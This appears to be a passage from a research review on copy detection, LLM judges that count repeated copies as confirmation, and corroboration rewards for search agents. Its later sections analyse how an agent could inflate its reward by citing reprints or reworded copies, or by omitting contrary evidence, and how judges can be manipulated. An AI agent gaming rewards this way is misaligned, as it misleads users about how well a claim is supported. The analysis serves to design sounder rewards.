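Raja calls the independence of chains "an idealization". His program checks for a shared narrator, a shared family of language models and a shared upstream source. Two chains can pass all three checks and still fail together, and he says the framework does not deal with separate sources that repeat the same inherited mistake. Hadith scholars faced a related problem and gave less weight to seemingly separate chains that all passed through one person.

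Grading sources also takes a lot of evidence. In a larger experiment with 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, Raja inserted errors at a different rate for each of four scrapers. The system recovered the grades of three but never graded the worst, which corrupted 18% of its claims. He attributes this to the scraper having handled too few of the claims used for grading. This is puzzling, because he says he assigned scrapers to claims at random with equal probability. Such gaps would be common on the open web, since most pages yield only a handful of facts.

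A search agent can record its own steps, from opening a page to writing the answer. It rarely has a record of how the information got from the reporter's notes through the news agency to the website, and usually has to infer this from the article itself.

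## Can copying be recognised in ordinary articles?

A reprint keeps most of the original's wording, so a program can often recognise it by comparing the two texts. This doesn't work if the copy has been reworded. Unlike copy detection for databases, though, it doesn't require a long record of two outlets' past answers or knowledge of which were wrong.

### Measuring shared wording

The usual method cuts each article into overlapping sequences of words. With sequences of five words, the first covers words 1 to 5, the next covers words 2 to 6, and so on. Suppose the newspaper's article about the flood contains this sentence:

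The flood damaged 340 houses near the old bridge on Monday night.

It has 12 words and therefore eight sequences, from "the flood damaged 340 houses" to "old bridge on Monday night". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The table compares the sentence with three edited versions.

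| Edited version | Sequences shared | Sequences in either | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flood damaged 340 houses near the old bridge. | 5 | 8 | 0.63 |
| The flood damaged 340 homes near the old bridge on Monday night. | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |
| Monday night's flood left 340 homes near the old bridge damaged. | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Cutting the end of the sentence leaves the other sequences intact, but changing "houses" to "homes" breaks all five sequences that contain the word. One such change matters little in a long article, but similarity falls quickly as changes accumulate. If an editor changes one word in twenty at random, each five-word sequence has a probability of 0.95⁵, or 0.77, of staying intact, and the similarity of the two articles falls to about 0.63. If the editor changes one word in ten, it falls to 0.42.

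Metales and colleagues treated two articles as near-copies if their similarity was at least 0.6. By this standard, a copied article still counts as a near-copy after an editor deletes 40% of the text, but not after the editor changes much more than one word in twenty.

### Finding copies among billions of pairs

A collection of 200,000 articles contains about 20 billion pairs, too many to compare in full. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, estimates how similar two articles are from a short list of numbers for each. It uses hash functions, which give every sequence a number that looks random but is the same wherever the sequence occurs. For each function, the program keeps only the lowest number given to any sequence in the article.

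The original sentence has eight sequences, and the version without its ending has only the first five. Suppose one function gives the eight sequences the numbers 52, 17, 88, 31, 64, 9, 70 and 45. The lowest number is 9 for the original and 17 for the shortened version, so the two don't match. Another function gives 23, 71, 6, 58, 90, 34, 12 and 77. The lowest number is now 6 for both versions, so they match. Each of the eight sequences is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the versions match if one of the five they share has it. The chance of a match is therefore 5/8, which is the Jaccard similarity of the two versions.

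Metales and colleagues used 64 hash functions, so about 40 of the 64 numbers would match for this pair. The standard error of the estimate is √(J(1 − J)/64), or about 0.06 for pairs near the threshold, so the program can misjudge pairs with a similarity close to 0.6.

Even comparing short lists for 20 billion pairs takes time, so programs first select likely pairs. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, splits the 64 numbers into 16 bands of four. The program examines a pair only if all four numbers match in at least one band. For two pages with similarity s, the probability of this is

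1 − (1 − s⁴)¹⁶

The formula gives about 3% for a similarity of 0.2, 64% for 0.5 and more than 99.9% for 0.8. So the program skips most unrelated pairs and keeps nearly all close copies, then calculates the exact similarity of the pairs it keeps.

The last step joins matching pairs into groups. If article A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one group, even if A and C don't match. This could connect very different articles, but it rarely did in the news collection. Only 5% of the groups with three or more articles contained a pair with a similarity below 0.6, and 98% of the articles in these groups were near-copies of the earliest one.

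A group shows which texts are similar but not how they became similar. Metales and colleagues give the example of two articles that each summarise the same press release and a third that copies one of them. All three may end up in one group, and the press release may not be in the collection. The earliest article in a group isn't necessarily the original. In their data, it was often on the website of an agency's client.

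### What rewording does

Metales and colleagues' program linked 92% of the edited reprints to the originals. These reprints had a median similarity of 0.81. The program linked none of the articles that three language models had reworded, for which the median was between 0.04 and 0.06. These similarities are so far below the threshold that lowering it slightly would hardly have helped.

Journalists can change a text just as thoroughly. *METER* (Clough, Gaizauskas and colleagues, 2002) examines how British newspapers reuse stories from the Press Association, the national news agency. In one agency story, a drink-driver "ran into the Queen Mother's official Daimler". A tabloid wrote that he "ploughed into the Queen Mother's limo". Of the 30 five-word sequences in the two full sentences, only one appears in both, a similarity of 0.03, although 14 of the 19 words in the tabloid's version also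 occur in the agency's.

Clough and colleagues therefore tried comparing shorter pieces of text. They used 944 newspaper stories that people had classified, using journalists' judgement, as wholly, partly or not derived from agency copy. For the court reports, counting shared single words identified these classes better than counting shared three-word sequences. Counting only words that appeared once in the newspaper's story worked slightly better. One reason is that even separate reports of a trial share phrases, such as quotations, while journalists who use agency copy usually change its phrasing.

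The best combination of measures confused wholly derived stories with separate ones only seven times. But it correctly classified just 192 of 341 partly derived stories, and classified 70 as not derived from the agency at all.

Measures that compare whole articles can also miss partial copying. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) searched French online news for identical passages of any length. When an outlet copied an article, it reproduced only 9.4% of the text on average. Two articles of equal length that share 9.4% of their sequences have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05, no higher than that of a reworded article and its original. The copied passage may still contain the figure a search agent wants to cite.

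### Looking for new names and figures

A reworded article usually keeps the original's names, dates and figures, whereas a reporter who investigates separately tends to find others. Metales and colleagues used this difference in another test. A program extracts the names, dates, amounts and quotations from both articles and calculates

novelty = items in the later article that the earlier one lacks / all items in the later article

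If the result is below 0.4, the program flags the later article as a copy. Suppose a reworded flood article contains ten such items, and two of them, a street name and a date, are not in the newspaper's version. Its novelty is 0.2, so the program flags it. An article by a reporter who interviewed other residents might have seven new items out of ten, a novelty of 0.7.

The table shows the results for articles that phi4 (one of the three language models) reworded, and for real articles that two of the researchers classified without seeing the scores.

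| Later article | Number tested | Median novelty | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded by phi4 | 200 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Reworded by phi4, with invented details | 200 | 0.31 | 74% |
| Written by a journalist from the same source | 63 | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 100 | 0.68 | 1% |

The test also caught 90% of the articles that Gemini 2.5 Flash had reworded and 81% of those from Llama 3.2. However, the researchers had told all three models to keep every name and number, which makes copies easier to detect. When they asked phi4 to add a few plausible made-up details, the test missed about a quarter of the copies.

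The program missed far more of the journalists' articles because journalists add material of their own. A journalist might take the figure of 340 houses from a press release, then interview a baker and look up the height of the last flood. The article contains many new names and figures, but the claim about the houses still has the same evidence root. The program can miss this because it compares whole articles, and independence has to be judged for each claim.

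Passing the test is only weak evidence that two articles are independent. Of the 163 pairs in the last two rows of the table, 39% shared a source. The test flagged 12 pairs, 11 of which shared a source, so a flag is strong evidence of a common source. But of the 151 pairs it did not flag, 52 (34%) also shared a source.

The test also doesn't measure whether two articles agree. "The minister confirmed the figure" and "the minister denied the figure" contain the same name, so a program that merges low-novelty articles may treat a contradiction as a copy.

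### Why simpler measures do about as well

Metales and colleagues compared the test with several standard measures. TF-IDF counts the words two texts share and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a language model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The table shows how well each measure separates copies from the 100 independent reports. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen copy looks more like a copy than a randomly chosen independent report does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

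| Measure | Articles reworded by phi4 | Articles journalists derived from a shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word sequences | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| TF-IDF | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Best embedding for each task | 0.97 | No more than 0.76 |
| New names, dates and figures | 0.98 | 0.61–0.63 |

TF-IDF probably does so well on reworded articles because it gives the most weight to rare words. These include names and figures, which make up much of what the novelty test extracts. The novelty test worked just as well when the researchers left out the quotations, which also suggests that names and figures account for most of its success.

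Embeddings have more difficulty recognising copies because two independent reports of the same flood mean much the same thing. Independent reports had a median similarity to the original of 0.84 to 0.94, depending on the embedding, compared with 0.89 to 0.98 for reworded articles. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with sentences. In one test, pairs with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings both had an average similarity above 0.7.

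The advantage of the novelty test is clearer when false alarms have to be rare. Metales and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it flagged 5% of a mixed set of other reports. At those thresholds, the novelty test detected 91% of phi4's reworded articles, compared with 75% for the best embedding, 64% for TF-IDF and 6% for five-word sequences.

The ranking of the measures is reversed for the journalists' articles. Five-word sequences do best because some of these articles keep long passages from their source. But the researchers chose only pairs with a similarity below 0.2, so a program with a threshold of 0.6 would have found none of them. None of these measures works well on both kinds of copy at a fixed threshold.

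Training on known copies can improve detection. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, collected 122,876 pairs of duplicate articles from historical news wires and used them to train neural networks. The networks found duplicates significantly better than MinHash-style methods and comparisons of shared word sequences, and one could process ten million articles on a single graphics card within hours. Each pair consisted of two reproductions of the same article, so the result doesn't show that training would also help with articles that journalists build from a press release and their own interviews.

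### How missed copies add up

A detection rate of 92% sounds high, but a program that counts sources has to recognise every copy. Suppose it misses each one with probability 0.08, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k copies passes as a new source is

1 − 0.92ᵏ

This is 22% for three copies, 57% for ten and 81% for twenty. Someone can therefore make a false claim look confirmed by publishing more copies, without making any of them harder to detect.

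Missing even a few copies can inflate a corroboration reward. Suppose the simple reward min(n, 3)/3 counted groups of copies instead of pages. A claim with a single source should then score one third, but one missed copy would raise its score to two thirds, and two would raise it to 1 if each were counted as a separate group. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least two is 19%.

In practice, misses are not independent. Metales and colleagues had phi4 reword each of 20 articles ten times and ran the novelty test on the copies. The program could link a copy to the original or to any copy it had already linked.

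| Reworded copies | Copies missed | Sets with at least one miss | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6% | 15% | 46% |
| With invented details | 20% | 50% | 90% |

The misses were concentrated in a few sets, which suggests that they depend more on the original article than on how the model rewords it. An article with few names, for example, might be hard to recognise in any wording.

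So most false claims would gain no extra sources, and far fewer would get through than the calculation above suggests. But those that get through tend to do so with several copies at once. The 6% of plain copies that the program missed came from three of the 20 articles. That is about four missed copies per article on average, more than enough for the full reward. These proportions are rough because they come from 20 articles and one model. Someone could also test different stories to look for one that evades the program.

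The chance of the opposite error, merging independent reports, also grows with the number of reports. Five independent reports form ten pairs, so if the program wrongly links 1% of such pairs, it has about a 10% chance of merging at least two of the five. With a sample of only 100 pairs, the true rate could be 5%, which would raise this chance to 40%. Metales and colleagues later ran both detectors on real articles into which they had inserted claims, and found that 12 of 1,038 independent groups (1.2%) had been put in the wrong place.

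A program can catch more derived articles if it is allowed to wrongly flag more independent ones. Raising the novelty threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the share of the journalists' derived articles that it catches from 17% to 30%, but it also increases the number of independent reports flagged from one to five out of 100.

### Evidence outside the text

Besides examining a story's wording, journalists who want to know where it came from look for an agency credit, check who owns the newspaper and compare publication times. Metales and colleagues propose using these signals to detect copying, but they did not test whether a program could do so.

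Agency credits are often missing from reworded stories, as the earlier comparison showed. A newspaper's ownership is easier to look up and harder to remove. A program could treat articles from two newspapers with the same owner as possible copies, even if the articles differ. But it would sometimes be wrong, because the newspapers may each send a reporter to the same event.

Cagé and colleagues collected 2.5 million documents that 86 French news outlets and the agency Reuters published online in 2013, and used a program to search them for phrases that credit another outlet with a story. Leaving aside copy from news agencies, only 3.4% of the documents named the competitor they had copied. A program that relied on such credits to detect this copying would miss nearly all of it.

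Timing can rule out a direction of copying, because an article can't derive from one that did not yet exist. Kuntur and colleagues used timing to trace the sources of English-language stories from the Slovenian Press Agency, which receives reports from foreign agencies in seven languages. They compared embeddings and found 8,432 pairs of similar sentences, then discarded 4,428 pairs in which the Slovenian agency had created its story before the foreign report arrived. The discarded pairs were more than half of the total, which is roughly what we would expect if the matches were coincidences spread evenly before and after each story. Many of the remaining 4,004 pairs may therefore be coincidences too.

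The length of the delay between two articles is weaker evidence of copying. Cagé and colleagues found that another outlet published the same story within four minutes in a quarter of cases, while the average delay was almost three hours. Four minutes is enough time to paste an agency report, but two reporters at the same press conference may also publish four minutes apart.

A search agent has a further difficulty because it sees only some of the articles about an event. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues built an index of news about the war between Iran and the United States for *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026). The index lists every outlet that published a given fact or comment, and when. Among the articles retrieved for a single query, 86.2% of the facts and comments cited in the answer seemed to come from only one outlet. In the full index, the share was 27.2%, and the average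 cited item appeared at about 22 outlets. The index shows which outlet published first, but not whether later outlets copied the fact or found it separately. An agent that compares only the pages it has opened may not have the earlier article that would show a connection between them.

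## Do language models used as judges treat copies as confirmation?

A training program often passes the cited pages to a judge, which scores the answer, without comparing the pages with one another. If reprints make the judge more likely to accept a claim, an agent can raise its score by citing them, even if the reward formula doesn't count pages.

In the flood example, the judge might reject the figure of 340 houses when an answer cites only the newspaper but accept it when the answer also cites the reprints. Training would then favour the answer with the reprints, as it does under the formula that counts pages.

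The risk depends on what the judge has to decide. Under a citation-support reward, the judge only checks whether the passages state the claim, so one clear passage is enough for the full score. Repetition can have more influence on a judge that decides whether the claim is true or how convincing the whole answer is.

### Eighty claims about invented people

Metales and colleagues tested four judges on claims about invented people, so that no model could check them against its training data. They made up facts about these people and wrote 80 false claims, such as that someone called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. They prompted each judge to act as a careful fact-checker and answer True or False. The prompt usually included one or more reports, each a single sentence under the name of an invented newspaper. A copy was the same sentence under another newspaper's name.

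The table shows the percentage of false claims each judge accepted. Llama 3.2 has 3 billion parameters and phi4 has 14 billion.

| What the judge saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten copies | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three reports in different words | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies from one newspaper | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
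| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three copies, with a false note that they are independent | 75 | 84 | 95 | 69 |
| Three copies, with a table of their origins | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |

Without a report, no judge accepted more than 1% of these claims. The judges accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the reports were almost their only evidence.

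To test whether chance could explain the rise, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts on the same claims with one report and with three copies. If copies made no difference, verdicts should switch in both directions about equally often. Llama 3.2 switched to True on 52 claims and phi4 on 55, and neither switched to False on any. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to True on 22 claims and to False on 12. A split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time by chance, so its rise is not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the claims after one report, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise.

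But when Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer Unsure, it accepted 11% of the claims with one report and 59% with three copies, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Copies therefore influenced this judge too, and the True-or-False format had partly hidden the effect.

Accepting more claims after seeing three copies may not be a mistake, because two reporters could easily write the same short sentence about someone's birthplace independently. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that if a copy and an independent report look the same, no fixed rule can give the right probability in both cases.

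The note about a shared source is therefore a better test, because it specifies which case applies. If a judge used the note correctly, its acceptance rate would return to the rate for one report. Llama 3.2's rate instead stayed at 74%, compared with 6% for one report, and phi4's stayed at 82%, compared with 21%.

### Names, notes and wording

In prompts where all three copies came from one newspaper, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, so it was apparently responding to the number of newspaper names. phi4 accepted 62%, so both the repeated sentence and the extra names seem to have made it accept more claims. Neither repetition nor extra names show that sources are independent, since a single agency story can appear under dozens of names.

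Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims when the three reports used different words. This is reasonable up to a point, because separate reporters usually write different sentences. But it also means an agent could gain more from citing reworded copies than from citing reprints, and reworded copies are harder for a program to detect.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded most strongly to the note about a shared source, but it overreacted. A judge that counted sources correctly would treat three labelled copies like one report. Gemini accepted none of the labelled claims, including the true ones, although it accepted 64% of the false claims when it saw one unlabelled report.

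The answer format probably explains part of the overreaction. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer Unsure, it did so for every labelled claim and for 89% of the claims with one unlabelled report. When it had to accept or reject, it rejected the labelled claims and accepted most of those with one unlabelled report. A reward based on these forced verdicts would give no credit to an honest answer that says all its pages reprint one agency story, and would often give full credit to an answer that leaves this out.

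The false note about independence did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance. But when Metales and colleagues labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. Someone could therefore try to make such a judge reject a true story by labelling its sources as copies.

The table of origins listed the same wire-story number beside each newspaper, with no instruction on what the judge should conclude. It lowered acceptance more than the note did for Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither affected phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and phi4 accepted fewer claims when identical reports came from Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News than when they came from invented newspapers, perhaps because identical text from rival organisations looks suspicious.

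Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. This can be rational, since perfect agreement among ten sources suggests copying, but the drop may have other causes here. Llama 3.2 also accepted fewer claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports, so the longer prompt alone may explain its drop. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit and were counted as rejections. Excluding those answers, phi4 accepted 61% of claims, still well below the 90% it accepted with three copies.

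Repetition had less effect when the models already knew the answer. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of false claims that contradicted a known fact from 7% to 24%, and its acceptance of true claims that updated a known fact from only 5% to 20%. Prior knowledge made the judge resist new information, whether true or false. A search agent mostly looks for things the model doesn't already know, so its judge will often lack this protection.

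### A repeated post against a government record

Repetition can also outweigh a more credible source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The two tables disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers measured source preference as

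P(table A's value, with sources named) − P(table A's value, without sources)

Suppose a model gives a value a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when that value comes from a government agency and the other value comes from a social media user. Its preference for the agency is then 10 percentage points. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that agents choosing between items also favoured those from certain sources, even when the alternatives met the same requirements.

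Schuster and colleagues then added support for the social media value in three ways, while the government agency still had one table. The last column shows how much the average preference changed.

| Support for the social media value | Tables with this value | Users named | Change in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users named above one table | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
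| One user, with the same table twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |

Repeated text influenced the models much more than the number of sources did. A second user made little difference unless the table also appeared twice. A second copy of the table had almost as much effect when it came from the same user as when it came from a different one, and it was enough to make all 13 models prefer the social media value.

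Instructing the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually did not restore the original preference. Additional training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in the government and social media comparison.

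Llama 3.2 3B was tested in both experiments. It preferred a table that one user had posted twice, but it accepted none of the claims that one newspaper had printed three times. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two equally plausible values, so repetition could decide the answer. In the other experiment, the model could answer False if the reports weren't convincing enough.

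### When a second message adds less

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that when two messages suggest the same answer, the second has less effect than the first. They studied 12 models on problems with answers that a model can work out or check, such as 4 × 28 + 15. The correct answer is 127, but a calculator or a user might suggest 137. The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to each answer before and after the suggestion, and described the change as follows:

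log odds after = w × log odds before + effect of the suggestion

Here the odds compare the suggested answer with another one. Under Bayes' rule, w is 1, so the model adds the new evidence to its earlier probabilities at their full weight. In the arithmetic problems, w was only 0.20 to 0.65, so a new suggestion also weakened the influence of those earlier probabilities.

It weakens the influence of earlier suggestions too. If w is 0.4, a second, equally strong suggestion adds 40% as much as the first, and the two together have 1.4 times the effect of one. The formula predicts this total whether the second suggestion is independent or an exact copy, so a small second effect doesn't prove that the model recognised a copy. For an exact copy, the total should stay at 1, because the second message contains no new evidence. Kawada and Kellis point out that a total below 1.4 would mean that the model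 had adjusted the effect of the second message in light of the first.

Copies changed many of phi4's and Llama 3.2's verdicts even though a second message has less effect, possibly because an acceptance rate exaggerates small changes in probability. Suppose one report gives a claim a probability of 45%, and two copies raise it to 55%. The copies have multiplied the odds by only about 1.5, but the verdict changes from False to True. Two independent sources with an accuracy of 80% would multiply the odds by 16. The 80 claims about invented people were much alike, so many could have passed 50% together.

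This can't explain the results of Schuster and colleagues, because they measured probabilities and still found changes of about 30 points. A better explanation for both experiments is that the models knew nothing about the fictional subjects. A model can check a message about a calculation against its own answer, but for an invented person it has only the reports. Copies also had little effect on facts that phi4 already knew, which supports this explanation. The newspaper names may also have contributed, since Llama 3.2 responded to copies only when they seemed to come from different newspapers.

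### People and false consensus

Human graders may have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), the psychologists Yousif, Aboody and Keil describe a failure to distinguish agreement based on separate evidence from agreement that goes back to one source. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites human studies, including this one, as the motivation for telling language models to count each source once. Another is an economics paper by Enke and Zimmermann (2019) on correlation neglect, the tendency to treat related pieces of information as if they were separate.

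Repetition can also influence people who count the sources correctly. In the illusory truth effect, people judge a statement to be more accurate if they have encountered it before. Schuster and colleagues compare their results to this effect and cite a 1992 study by Begg and colleagues in which it outweighed the credibility of the source. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that one person who repeats an opinion can sound like many, even to listeners who know that the statements share a source.

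The two effects call for different remedies. Labeling copies may help people who don't notice that claims share a source, but it may not help people who find a claim more believable just because it is repeated. Both phi4 and Llama 3.2 kept accepting copied claims after a note labeled the copies, so labels alone would not fix these judges. Even if labels also fail to help some people, that doesn't show that models and people make the mistake for the same reason.

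### Do newer models count correctly?

The judges Metales and colleagues tested are small or date from 2025, and most of the models Schuster and colleagues tested are older. Shao and colleagues tested several newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In their test, two sources each give three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. The reports from one source may be independent of one another, complete copies, or something in between. The prompt states how they are related, so a program can calculate the exact probability of each answer and compare it with the model's.

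Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. They also treated a reworded copy almost exactly like a word-for-word copy. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave repeated reports too much weight. For three agreeing reports from one source, the table shows how many independent reports they are worth and how much weight Haiku gave them.

| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct weight | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
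|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (complete copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

With even prior odds, three complete copies justify a probability of 65%, but giving them a weight of 2.9 raises it to 86%. GPT-6 Luna, the fourth model, made a different mistake and often answered with the prior probability from the prompt. The two accurate models reasoned before they answered, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off. This may explain part of the difference, but the researchers didn't vary the setting separately.

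Shao and colleagues also told the models to use only the first report from each source. When the reports were complete copies, this instruction reduced Haiku's typical error from about 18 percentage points to 3. When the reports were independent, it raised the error of Opus and Sol from almost zero to about 21 points, because they followed it and ignored good evidence. Telling a judge to count each source once can therefore make it less accurate if it already weighs the evidence correctly.

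The task is easier than judging real articles because it states the exact correlation. When a follow-up test described the relationship between reports in words instead of numbers, Opus and Sol still took it into account, but their answers were less exact.

Other experiments with recent models have less reassuring results. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied whether the evidence was independent. Varying independence changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. GPT-6 Sol consistently chose the source with the better record of past accuracy, which may be why independence had so little effect on its choices.

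A model can also recognise that sources share an origin and still give them too much weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in checking medical claims. A later analysis of WOSCOPS, a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug, may add useful detail, but it isn't a second independent study. Kawada and Kellis found a similar failure on logic problems. Models that rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when it came up as a suggestion.

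Training can narrow this gap. Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on reports with links that showed which ones only repeated earlier observations. After ordinary training on the correct probabilities, the models barely distinguished these repeats from new evidence. Eight repeats shifted their log odds by about 1, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. Huang and colleagues then added penalties for changing the answer after a repeat and for responding incorrectly to new evidence. With these penalties, the shift fell to about 0.1, and the models still responded to new observations. But both models depend on the links between reports, and a program that scores a search agent would first have to work out those links from the pages.

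## What does a search agent learn when corroboration is rewarded?

Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model, a language model that scores answers during training, to identify from the pages themselves which sources share an evidence root. They then used its scores to train an agent.

### Six checks in order

Their method is called Cross-Source Evidence Grounding. The reward model reads the question, the pages that the search returned and the answer with its citations. Each page comes with its website, its publication date and a rating of the site's authority. The model applies up to six checks and stops at the first one the answer fails. The number of that check becomes the answer's label, and an answer that fails none of them gets a 7. The reward is

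(label − 1) / 6

| Check | What the answer must do | Label if it fails | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a retrieved page on the right subject for its main claim | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Cite at least two sources that support the claim | 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | Have at least two evidence roots among those sources | 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Acknowledge any serious disagreement among the retrieved pages | 4 | 0.50 |
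| 5 | Keep the sources' conditions and limits or, if they disagree, say which source takes which side | 5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | If the sources disagree, weigh their authority and dates, or admit that the evidence can't settle the matter | 6 | 0.83 |
| – | Pass every check | 7 | 1.00 |

In the flood example, an answer that cites only the newspaper for the 340 damaged houses gets a 2. Adding a reprint raises the label to 3. If the answer also cites an insurer who inspected the houses and reached the same figure, it passes the third check. The sixth check applies only when the sources disagree, so an answer whose sources agree can get a 7 after five checks.

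For the third check, the model groups the sources cited for the main claim by evidence root. Signs of a shared root include nearly identical wording, the same quotations or exact figures, and credits such as "according to AP". Zhao and colleagues chose to count roots because almost every answer would pass a check that counted websites.

These signs have the same weaknesses as text matching: they can miss a reworded copy and mistake two correct counts for copying.

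### False corroboration in answers that passed

Zhao and colleagues first applied the checks to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. Every answer had already passed the service's automatic check of the final answer. In 85 of them (33.2%), the answer cited several pages that all traced back to one evidence root. Another 32 overlooked a conflict between the retrieved pages, and 23 had no valid citation. Only 85 answers passed every check.

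Four answers failed because they cited a single source. Adding the 85 cases of false corroboration brings the number of answers that relied on one evidence root to 89. A rule requiring two sources would have caught only those four.

Its own training may have taught the assistant to cite several pages, since the answers also had to satisfy a rubric written for the service. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether this rubric rewarded extra citations, and they give no error rate for the 256 labels. The true share of false corroboration could be higher if the checks missed reworded copies, or lower if they mistook matching figures for copying.

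Other models had similar trouble when they wrote answers from the same 256 sets of search results. The share of answers that failed one of the first three checks was 52% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 70% for Qwen3-8B and 84% for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 44% for Tencent's assistant. The comparison favours the assistant, because its wrong answers had been removed beforehand and the other models' had not.

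### Training the reward model

Training a reward model requires examples of every kind of failure, but few ordinary answers reach the later checks. Zhao and colleagues therefore constructed examples from real questions and search results. They grouped the pages that supported the main claim by evidence root and added new pages where an example needed, say, a second independent report or a contradiction. They then had the answer rewritten to fail at a chosen check.

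At first, the format of the inserted pages revealed the labels. A simple rule that looked for short texts with a standard date format and no leftover web clutter found 90.5% of the inserted pages with no false alarms, so a model could have learned to recognise them instead of judging the evidence. After the researchers changed the inserted pages to match the format of the surrounding pages, the rule found none of them.

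For the test set, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether 1,856 constructed examples failed where they were supposed to, and 1,718 did. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then tried to reproduce every step of the judgement. Human experts made the final selection, discarding 332 examples whose verdicts they disagreed with and 226 that were too easy, which left 1,160.

The main reward model started as Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and labelled 38.3% of test cases correctly. Training it to imitate a larger model's judgements raised this to 54.7%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts then raised it to 83.9%. Without this training, GLM-5.3-Flash did slightly better, at 86.6%, but it wrote over six times as much text per judgement. The extra text matters because training an agent for 200 rounds took around 300,000 judgements.

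The reward model had an F-measure of 0.89 on the independence check alone, averaged over passes and failures. The experts had removed cases whose verdicts they disputed, so the model may do less well on the ordinary web, where copying is often ambiguous.

### What the scale encourages

Simple arithmetic shows the incentives in Zhao and colleagues' scale, which they don't analyse. An answer with one source earns 0.17. Adding a reprint doubles this to 0.33, although the reprint adds no evidence. The scale is still much better than the formula min(n, 3)/3, under which two reprints raise the reward to 1. Under Zhao and colleagues' scale, any number of reprints earns 0.33 if the reward model recognises them, and an agent that finds an independent second source can earn up to 1.

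How strongly training reinforces citing the reprint depends on what the agent's other attempts find. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a question. Six cite only the newspaper and receive a reward of 0.17 each, one adds a reprint and receives 0.33, and one finds the insurer's inspection and receives 1. Their advantages are about −0.43, +0.14 and +2.43, so training mainly reinforces the search for independent evidence.

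Now suppose that nobody inspected the houses, so there is no second evidence root. Six attempts cite only the newspaper and get an advantage of −0.54, while two add a reprint and get +1.62. These advantages would be the same if the reprint had earned the full score, because the program divides by the spread of the group's scores. The cap of 0.33 therefore gives little protection for claims with only one root.

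The order of the checks also means that an answer that has two independent sources but ignores contrary evidence earns 0.50, three times as much as one that honestly cites the only source available. An answer that exaggerates what two independent sources found can earn 0.67, because the scale doesn't test for exaggeration until the fifth check.

An answer that carefully presents a disagreement between sources may also earn nothing for doing so. Suppose the newspaper reports 340 damaged houses, the fire brigade reports 290, and the answer gives both figures. If the reward model treats 340 as the main claim, only one source supports it, and the answer may fail the second check.

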